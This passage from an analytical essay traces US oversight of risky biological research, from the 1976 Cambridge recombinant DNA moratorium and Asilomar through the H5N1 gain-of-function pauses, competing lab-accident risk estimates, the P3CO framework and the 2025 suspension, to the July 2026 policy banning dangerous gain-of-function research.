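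Local governments could go further. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by critics of the research, reported at the time that after the second hearing the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels. The halt ended up lasting until February 1977.

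The council also wanted a citizen review board. In a letter to the council, the city manager rejected filling it with supporters and opponents of the research (City of Cambridge, 1976). Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. Cambridge Day (2026) says they worked like a jury and heard both sides. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

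At the hearings, councillors had asked scientists whether there was zero risk, and the scientists had answered in probabilities. The board did not require zero risk, and unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, such as mandatory safety training and a city committee to supervise the work. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council made these recommendations law in February 1977, after rejecting Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city.

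### Scientists as judges of their own work

Critics objected from the start that scientists were deciding whether their own experiments were safe. The activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists, asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed it. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, later criticised how the organisers had selected participants and handled dissent. He thought they should have sought out specialists in infectious disease, the environment and workers' health. Anderson, who had managed epidemics, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had handled dangerous microbes.

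Self-interest did not always favour weaker rules, though, because each group of specialists had reason to want lenient rules for its own work but less reason to protect the work of others. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids, learned that no plasmid expert had attended the planning meeting for the 1974 appeal. Fearing that the committee might single out his field, he threatened to write a separate letter, and Berg then asked him to sign the committee's letter. Specialists at Asilomar also suspected that outsiders would restrict their work.

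The agenda was also narrow. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people because time was short and such uses seemed remote. That is a reasonable defence for a conference about laboratory safety, but it does not justify omitting weapons. Neither the 1974 letter nor the Asilomar statement mentions deliberate misuse. Weakened strains and sealed cabinets protect against accidents but do little to stop someone who intends harm and can choose a different strain.

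The main defence of leaving the decision to experts is practical. The people who wrote the rules understood the experiments, could agree on limits within months, and belonged to the small community that had to obey them. Berg and Singer add that this approach avoided restrictive national legislation and produced guidelines that NIH could relax as knowledge grew. Krimsky himself accepted that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

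Cambridge is a partial counterexample. Its lay board took only a few months to reach conclusions close to the experts'. But the board started from the experts' guidelines and did not have to design a containment system, so its success is better evidence that laypeople can judge such a system than that they could have designed one.

Some scientists drew the opposite lesson, that the pause had brought public suspicion on harmless work. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents had taken the scientists' restraint as a sign of guilt. According to the magazine Distillations, an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he did not know what he would do given the choice again.

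### The proposal to replace the guidelines

The NIH guidelines stayed in place after most of the fears behind them had faded. According to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995. NIH (2018) proposed removing the advisory committee from the guidelines, which would leave much of the review to institutions' own committees.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The current ones apply based on the technique a researcher uses, so they can cover a harmless modified microbe but leave out an unmodified one that causes disease. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would instead cover laboratory research on biohazards in general. These would include natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms, and toxins, wherever they pose a known or potential risk to human health. The guidelines would no longer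 cover genetically modified plants.

The draft would also change who judges the evidence. At present, an institution needs NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. An NIH comparison (2026) shows that the draft would keep this requirement for the first request involving microbes in the two most dangerous groups, but let the institution's own committee decide requests involving less dangerous ones. A single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments, which the current rules do not allow. In return, institutions would have to post all their incident reports online. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and the final policy would take effect six months after publication.

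## The gain-of-function pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to pause work that could make the viruses more dangerous, and in October 2014 the US government withheld new funding for such work. Both pauses lasted far longer than planned and ended once officials had drawn up a new review procedure. Nobody had shown by then that the experiments were safe, although the government paid for a serious attempt to assess their risks during the second pause.

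### The ferret studies and the 2012 moratorium

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to learn whether it could evolve to do so. According to the 2021 article *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they were looking for genetic markers that health agencies could watch for in wild viruses. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in influenza research.

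The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on biological research that could be misused, to review both papers before publication. The board could not forbid publication. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it first advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it considered revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12–6 for the other. By then the viruses already existed, and the United States still had no general policy on whether anyone should make such viruses.

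In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. They would do no work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They defended their research as safe and important but acknowledged the "intense public debate" about it.

The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. After about ten months, three leading influenza researchers argued that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. In January 2013 the original signatories, with one addition, declared the moratorium over. One development they cited was a workshop the month before, where NIH had discussed draft rules for deciding which H5N1 projects to fund. NIH issued those rules in February, after the moratorium had ended. Under them, the most worrying proposals needed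 approval from NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). So the researchers resumed because a review procedure was being prepared, while the danger of the ferret viruses to people was as uncertain as it had been a year earlier.

### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 some of the country's best laboratories had a run of accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH shipped live anthrax bacteria they thought were dead, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but anyone defending the ferret studies had to rely on good laboratories avoiding such mistakes.

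The scientists of the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and a comparison with safer approaches. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They added that its results are often unforeseeable, which makes it hard to weigh the risks and benefits accurately.

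The critics wanted to reverse the burden of proof. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) borrowed a test from the Nuremberg Code on human experiments. It requires research that endangers life to bring benefits that offset the risk and cannot be obtained by safer means. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, summarizes these critics as holding that creating potential pandemic pathogens was unjustified unless objective, quantitative analysis proved otherwise.

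On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause that gave them part of what they wanted. The government would release no new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could continue testing natural strains unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

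The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year. It had asked for an assessment of risks and benefits before then, but it set no level of risk that the experiments had to stay below, so in principle the pause could end whatever the assessment found.

The 2014 pause was also limited in reach. The U.S. Government (2014) explained in a list of questions and answers the following month that it had stopped the affected work under contracts but had only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause did not cover privately funded work. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21. NPR (2014) reported that after two months NIH had exempted seven, including five studies that used mice as a model for MERS. NIH eventually exempted ten.

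Researchers complained that the pause stopped too much work. Officials said they did not intend it to affect influenza surveillance, but KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that scientists had told a federal advisory committee the pause was halting important public health work. Kawaoka, who had already waited a year, told NPR (2014) that he did not know what else critics needed and that nobody could satisfy those who wanted "zero risk". In print, however, critics had asked for a credible number for the risk, and two of them soon offered one.

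### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a laboratory infects one of its workers by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. For the infection rate, they used reports to the CDC from laboratories registered to hold dangerous microbes. Workers at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels of containment, had caught four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of influenza outbreaks, the chance that an infection spreads widely from one worker was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

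They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, or about 17 million to 1.6 billion people. Even the lowest estimates combined imply roughly 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called this estimate an illustration. They said it could be too high, because many of the laboratories exceed the BSL3 standard and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true BSL3 rate was probably higher, and because some countries have laxer standards than the United States.

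Fouchier replied within six weeks in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He began with the same CDC reports and adjusted them for conditions in Rotterdam, where staff handle the virus through gloves in airtight cabinets and work in pairs when handling animals. He concluded that an infection followed by onward transmission would occur there less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's by a factor of about 40 million.

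| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded infections | Four, of any kind, per 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than one viral infection per 70,000 person-years, with ten workers | About 14 |
| Extra containment and training | No adjustment | Assumed to cut infections at least tenfold | 10 |
| Vaccination | No adjustment | Prevents 65% of infections | About 3 |
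| Prompt antiviral drugs | No adjustment | Prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| Virus shed by a treated, vaccinated worker | No adjustment | Assumed to fall a hundredfold | 100 |
| Quarantine | No separate adjustment | Cuts spread a hundredfold | 100 |
| Adaptation to ferrets | No adjustment | Halves spread between people | 2 |

Counting only viral infections may lower the estimated risk very little. None of the infections reported to the CDC involved a virus, so Fouchier counted fewer than one where Lipsitch and Inglesby had counted four. His laboratory also had only ten workers, compared with an average of about 34 people per laboratory in the CDC data. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) answered that, by the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.15% with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, hardly below their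 own 0.2%. They added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Russia, Taiwan and Britain, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the safety measures. Fouchier had no data on how much the extra containment helped and assumed that it reduced the risk by a factor of ten. Lipsitch and Inglesby called that figure arbitrary, though they agreed that some reduction was justified. They thought his allowances for vaccines and drugs partly double-counted protection, because laboratories in the CDC records already vaccinated and treated staff against many of the microbes they handled. Based on clinical studies, they estimated that a vaccinated and treated worker would be five to eight times less infectious, whereas Fouchier had assumed a hundred times.

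Fouchier based his quarantine figure on how many people a worker would meet. An adult normally meets about 100 people in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet at most a partner. But quarantine and prompt drug treatment both work only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together cannot reduce the average chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Multiplying the factors assumes that the measures fail independently, but a single unnoticed mistake can defeat several at once.

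In the three recent CDC accidents that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, staff took material out of a containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. The people exposed in such a case might work down the corridor, unvaccinated and with no reason to report a fever. The figure of 33 billion years does not account for such accidents. The reasoning applied earlier to particle colliders also applies here. If there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's barriers fail in this way, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate then applied, the risk would be about one in ten million per year.

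Their own estimate could still be wrong, because it rests on four infections, none of them viral. Fouchier notes that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infection. But a rate of 0.2% would predict only one infection per laboratory every 500 years, so a decade without a recorded infection in a small field cannot distinguish between the two estimates.

Fouchier used a small factor for ferret adaptation because he thought viruses adapted to ferrets would spread less well between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this would also reduce the benefits of the studies, which were supposed to reveal which wild viruses threatened people. If only a quarter of the ferret-adapted viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, but a health agency that used the results to choose its targets would choose wrongly three times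 out of four. I think this is the strongest point in their reply because it applies whatever the true infection rate is.

Klotz (2015), of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, showed how much the estimated risk for the field as a whole depends on the choice of infection rate. Over ten years in 30 laboratories, the chance that at least one infection reaches the community is 45% using the CDC rate and 0.03% using Fouchier's. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that Klotz had not justified his numbers scientifically. Both sides expected the government's own assessment to be better.

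### Gryphon Scientific's assessment

NIH commissioned that assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, and the NSABB advised on its design. Rocco Casagrande led the work, which took eight months and produced a report of about a thousand pages. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes three parts: a quantitative study of accidents, a partly quantitative study of theft and other deliberate acts, and a study of benefits.

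Gryphon's team estimated the risk from accidents by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak would escape local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. They compared modified viruses with natural ones to assess how much an experiment would change the risk, but did not try to determine how large the risk was to begin with.

They found that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Most of the modifications they examined left the risk unchanged or raised it to a level below that of the worst natural strain. The main exception, a virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected, would be riskier than any known natural strain. Stricter containment could offset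 some of the increases in risk. They also calculated that deliberate acts would pose as much risk as all accidents combined if someone secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years.

Even the natural strain used as the benchmark changed between January and February 2016. In January it was the 1918 influenza virus, which caused the deadliest influenza pandemic on record. By February the team had accounted for the partial immunity many people now have to that virus from exposure to its 2009 relative. The 1957 pandemic strain then became the riskiest natural virus, although it is only about a tenth as deadly as the 1918 virus.

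The team could not say whether Fouchier or his critics were closer to the truth about absolute risk. Most laboratory accidents begin with a human error, such as a spill, a cut or a badly fitted respirator, and Casagrande told a National Academies meeting that almost nobody had measured how often such errors happen in biology. His team found data on animal bites but had to borrow the rest from other industries. This lack of data "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk". Comparing two viruses in the same laboratory avoids much of the problem, because the unknown error rate affects both and largely cancels out.

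But a funder needs more than a ratio to decide whether to go ahead. A twofold increase may be unacceptable in a pandemic strain, even if a hundredfold increase in a weakened virus is trivial. Casagrande said that nobody could interpret his results for modified viruses without an agreed limit for work on natural ones. He also asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on modified strains while still funding work on natural strains that posed a greater pandemic risk. His question is a fair challenge to the pause, though it could equally support tighter limits on work with the natural strains.

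The benefits were hard to measure for different reasons. The team collected the arguments on both sides from the literature, wrote to the authors, and interviewed researchers and specialists in vaccines, drugs and surveillance. They judged that several kinds of influenza and coronavirus research had "critical benefits", such as creating animal models of coronavirus disease for testing treatments. For other questions, they thought safer methods might also work. These judgments were qualitative and included no estimate of lives saved, so they could not be weighed against expected deaths in a threshold calculation.

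Better interviewing would probably not have solved the problem of measuring the research's benefits. A finding about a virus saves lives only if it leads to a better decision about a vaccine or an outbreak. Lipsitch and Inglesby had pointed out that no one had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic, so there were no past successes by which to judge the claimed value for surveillance. They also argued that the research should be compared with whatever else the money could buy. Unforeseen discoveries are a reason to fund science in general, but those alternatives might produce them too.

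Outsiders had little time to examine the results. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015), Klotz complained of having less than a month to review a thousand pages and covered only the chapter about accidents.

### From a class of experiments to single projects

The NSABB settled its advice at a meeting on 24 May 2016. It proposed extra review for a narrow category of projects, those that researchers could reasonably expect to create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It did not declare gain-of-function research safe or unsafe. The need for extra review now depended on the likely product rather than the starting virus. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the product of an experiment in advance. Epstein answers that a policy has to rely on expectations, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn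 whether to allow it.

A project in that category would qualify for funding only if it met a list of conditions. For example, the pathogen had to be one that could arise naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. Reviewers also had to find that the potential benefits justified the potential risks. The burden of proof stayed on the researcher, and such a project still got no federal money until officials approved it. The standard of proof was now a judgment about each proposal, with no numerical limit on risk. Fouchier had predicted this in December 2014, when he told NPR that quantitative analysis was "close to impossible" and that the outcome would be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

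The White House turned the advice into guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own version that December. On 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause for NIH. The pause formally remained in force for any other department without its own review process. Two of the frozen projects went through the new HHS review in 2018, and both were approved after changes to reduce their risks and increase their benefits.

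Collins played down the difference, describing the new policy in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* as a way of "regularizing the process" by which NIH had already exempted ten projects. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the policy did not explicitly require benefits to exceed risks. Lipsitch argued that researchers could always meet the condition about safer methods by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets.

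### Whether the pause achieved anything

There is a case that the pause helped produce a policy. The NSABB had proposed a framework for overseeing research open to misuse in June 2007, but *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 editorial, notes that no policy followed for almost five years, until the H5N1 papers forced one. No experiments were on hold in those years, so nobody was in a hurry. The pause gave researchers a reason to want a policy and critics a reason to specify one. It led to the most detailed risk assessment the field had seen, and to a definition of the worrying work based on the expected pathogen instead of a list of viruses. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Lipsitch called the result "a small step forward".

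The case against the pause is that it left the two sides roughly where they had started. Ebright still doubted that the benefits exceeded the harms, and Lipsitch still thought a proper review should reject such experiments. Fouchier was glad to resubmit his proposals. Tom Inglesby would have liked to see the new review working before the pause ended. Paul Duprex, a Boston University microbiologist, said that colleagues' work had been on hold and that it was unclear whether the stalled experiments might have moved the field forward. The new policy did not end the argument, and the government suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again in 2025.

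Both accounts fit the facts, because the pause required a policy but not an answer about risk. The government might have come closer to an answer if it had used the three years to collect the missing data. Casagrande wanted biology to invest at least as much in studying human error as the nuclear, chemical and transport industries do. Observers could count spills, badly fitted respirators and mislabelled samples in ordinary laboratories without anyone making a new virus. The October 2014 plan included expert advice, public meetings and a policy, but no such studies.

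## Reviewing pathogen experiments one by one

After the 2014 pause, the US government relied on project review, in which officials judge one proposed experiment at a time. When a researcher applies for funding, someone decides whether the proposal needs special scrutiny. If it does, a panel reviews it, and the funder then pays for the work, pays for a changed version or refuses. Most research continues without this delay. But the panel sees only flagged proposals, so even strict criteria can fail if the initial screening misses risky work. The government has rewritten its review rules twice since 2017. The latest version, from July 2026, changes what the panel must find before an agency can fund a project.

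### The 2017 framework

In December 2017, HHS adopted a framework called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It applied to proposals to make a likely pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Funding agencies were supposed to refer such proposals to a department-level review group. The group applied conditions based on the NSABB's advice about benefits and safer methods, and considered whether the researchers could do the work safely.

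NIH had referred only four projects for review by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Three became acceptable for funding after researchers changed them or removed some of the work, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the review group found no feasible safer way to answer the same question.

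Four referrals in more than seven years could mean that researchers seldom propose such work, or that the filter missed some of it. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, an internal committee decided which proposals under consideration for funding needed department-level review. Researchers whose work the committee flagged could accept that review, remove the worrying part, or submit a new proposal. Some dangerous experiments may therefore have been dropped without counting as referrals, which would be a success for the system. As an example of the filter missing something, Britschgi (2025) argues in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the group should have reviewed NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China but never did.

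Outsiders have had trouble telling which explanation is right because HHS published little about its decisions. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS standardise the terms it used to identify these proposals, and tell the public what expertise the reviewers had and how they applied the criteria. HHS had not carried out these recommendations by December 2025. The framework also did not cover privately funded work. Boston University officials said a disputed study at the university fell outside the rules for this reason, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

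Wolinetz (2024) defended the American system, telling a Senate committee that it was arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the complaint that funders were deciding which of their own grants needed further review.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy to replace P3CO and older rules on research that others could misuse as a weapon. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. In an opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts called the policy the "clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science", but wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded work. Britschgi points out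 that agencies such as NIH would still have decided which experiments qualified for the tougher review. A year later a new president ordered officials to revise or replace the policy, which left little time to see how well it worked.

### The suspension of 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. It broadly defined "dangerous gain-of-function research", ended federal funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had until 2 September to write one.

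NIH stopped considering new grants for such research two days after the order. In June it announced that it would suspend existing grants too. This went further than the 2014 pause, when the government only asked researchers with grants to stop voluntarily. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, researchers had less than two weeks to report affected work.

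In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, and hardly anyone was satisfied with the list. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous pandemic. Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly.

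Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticised P3CO, told Britschgi that the suspension had the opposite problem, because NIH staff in charge of virology grants had not reported the relevant projects. By his count, dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the order's definition and should have stopped. If both complaints are right, the suspension halted a good deal of harmless work and missed much of what it was meant to stop. That would be predictable, since people were asked to apply a broad definition to their own projects in a hurry.

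OSTP then missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He told Britschgi that officials had mainly argued about how much the public would see and whether some agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The government released a policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The suspension had no end date of its own, so the affected researchers' work stayed on hold during the delay.

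### What counts as dangerous

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. To count as DGOF, research has to meet two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
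2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

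Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The harm can also come from the spread of dangerous information.

The second condition matters a great deal because the first is easy to meet. The definition of a biological agent includes almost any microbe that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage materials. A study that changed which weeds a fungus can infect would achieve the fifth outcome, but P3CO would not have covered it because that policy dealt only with likely causes of a human pandemic. Such a study is exempt from the ban only if nobody could expect it to seriously damage farming, the environment or anything else on the list.

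A second category, potential DGOF research, "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and in the same serious consequences. An agency may fund this work after an outside review. The policy counts an outcome as potential only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

The choice between a ban and a review therefore depends on telling a substantial risk from a non-trivial likelihood, and the policy gives no number for either. Suppose reviewers agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, and that the new virus could cause an epidemic. Under the policy, one reviewer could reasonably call that a substantial risk and forbid the experiment, while another could reasonably call it only non-trivial and consider ways to change the experiment.

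### One proposal, step by step

A university team might want to know whether a flu virus now circulating in people could become resistant to a widely used drug. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and attest to that in writing. Resistance to a useful drug is the third outcome on the list, so she cannot simply declare that the policy does not apply.

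She then goes to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she submits the proposal. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate. The funding agency then checks her attestation and looks for dangers that she and the university missed.

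If the agency is interested in funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research takes place. The team might propose using a weakened strain that spreads poorly between people. This would make the study safer, but the weakened strain might respond to the drug differently from the virus doctors see in patients.

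The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days if practicable. If the panel is satisfied that even a drug-resistant version of the weakened strain could not do serious harm, the project is not DGOF research and the agency may fund it. If the team insists on using the circulating strain, the panel would probably have to classify the work as DGOF, because the study seeks resistance in a virus that already spreads between people.

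Once the team had a grant, the university's committee would check at least once a year that it was following the plan. If the work began to look like DGOF research, the team would have to stop immediately and inform the agency within 24 hours. A team that fails "to recognize and report" such a development can lose its funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, so an honest misjudgment might also bring a penalty. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university.

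A researcher could try to avoid review by attesting that her project raises no concern. The panel may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, so a false one has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited. Across four false attestations, the chance that at least one is audited is at most 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. The policy sets no minimum audit rate, so the chance could be much lower. Universities may be more worried about a clause that makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay. The clause invokes the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue people who obtain federal money through false statements.

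### How the burden moved

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS preparedness agency, says that everyone involved must attest that the research is outside the prohibited categories "before funding or work may proceed". The policy differs from the 2017 framework in more than this added declaration.

| Part of the rule | P3CO, 2017 | Policy of July 2026 |
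|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Enhancement of likely pandemic pathogens | Work with any harmful biological agent that fits the definitions |
| Default | Ordinary funding decision, unless the funder refers the project | No money for DGOF research; potential DGOF research waits for review |
| Burden of proof | The researcher, after referral | The researcher, from the application onward |
| Standard of proof | Benefits justify risks, and no safer method is as good | The project is not DGOF research |
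| Judge | A review group within HHS | A government-wide panel recommends and the agency decides |
| Enforcement | Refusal of funds | Audits, loss of funds, up to five years' ineligibility |
| Condition for release | Department-level review, usually followed by changes | A review that finds the project is not DGOF research |

Under P3CO, a researcher could admit that an experiment was dangerous and still get approval by showing that it was valuable and that no safer alternative would work. Under the 2026 policy, that admission will usually end the application, because the panel's review is meant "to ensure research does not meet the definition of DGOF research". The policy has no explicit rule for cases the panel cannot decide, but by that wording the panel should refuse approval.

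This requires researchers to predict convincingly a result they do not yet have. In the Science report, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, repeated the objection that researchers often cannot know an experiment's result in advance. That objection is weaker here than it would be against a rule requiring certainty, because researchers can often say which results are likely, and they need to show only that a listed outcome is not a substantial risk or would do no great harm.

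Containment also matters less than it did at Asilomar, where scientists let risky work resume behind air locks and in weakened bacteria. In 2026, weakening the strain could still help an applicant because it changes what the experiment might create, but doing the same experiment in a better laboratory would probably help much less. The policy defines a risk mitigation plan as a way to prevent DGOF research, not a plan for performing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". The exclusion of potential DGOF research seems to conflict with another passage, which requires researchers with approved potential DGOF projects to follow a risk mitigation plan. Agencies will have to explain in their guidance which passage governs.

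### Whether benefits still count

The policy opens by stating that the benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". On its own, this statement means that Congress or the White House has left reviewers nothing to weigh. But a footnote to the definition acknowledges that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and requires that this benefit "be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences".

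The footnote can be read in two ways. If reviewers subtract a project's benefits from its harm before deciding whether it is DGOF research, a sufficiently useful experiment does not count as DGOF, and reviewers are still making something close to the old P3CO judgment. If they decide on the danger first, the footnote can help only projects they have already found to be outside the ban. The first reading fits the footnote's placement better, since it is attached to the definition, while the second fits the absolute wording of the ban. Two honest panels could reach opposite decisions on the flu project solely because they read the footnote differently.

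Even on the broader reading, the footnote mentions only countermeasures, so it would do little to support the 2011 ferret studies, whose main promised benefit was showing health agencies which wild viruses to watch. The panel receives a full assessment of benefits and may consider other relevant information, but the policy does not specify how much weight to give this kind of benefit.

The head of an agency may request an expedited review, normally within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The agency head must first consult the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The passage does not exempt the project from the ban on DGOF research, so on its face it allows a faster review but not a waiver. Under the 2014 pause, by contrast, an agency head could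 exempt urgent work outright.

Weighing benefits would be difficult even with clearer instructions. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One who thought it had said it provided a quick way to test whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One who disagreed said that developers respond to threats found in nature, not ones created in a laboratory. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but a panel of specialists could easily split the same way.

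### Supporters and critics

*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) calls the new system a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition of such research. The administration's best argument for the system is that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work, a point that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya made in The Wall Street Journal, according to the Science report. The handful of P3CO referrals gives him a reason to want outsiders involved, and the new panel can audit projects that nobody referred to it.

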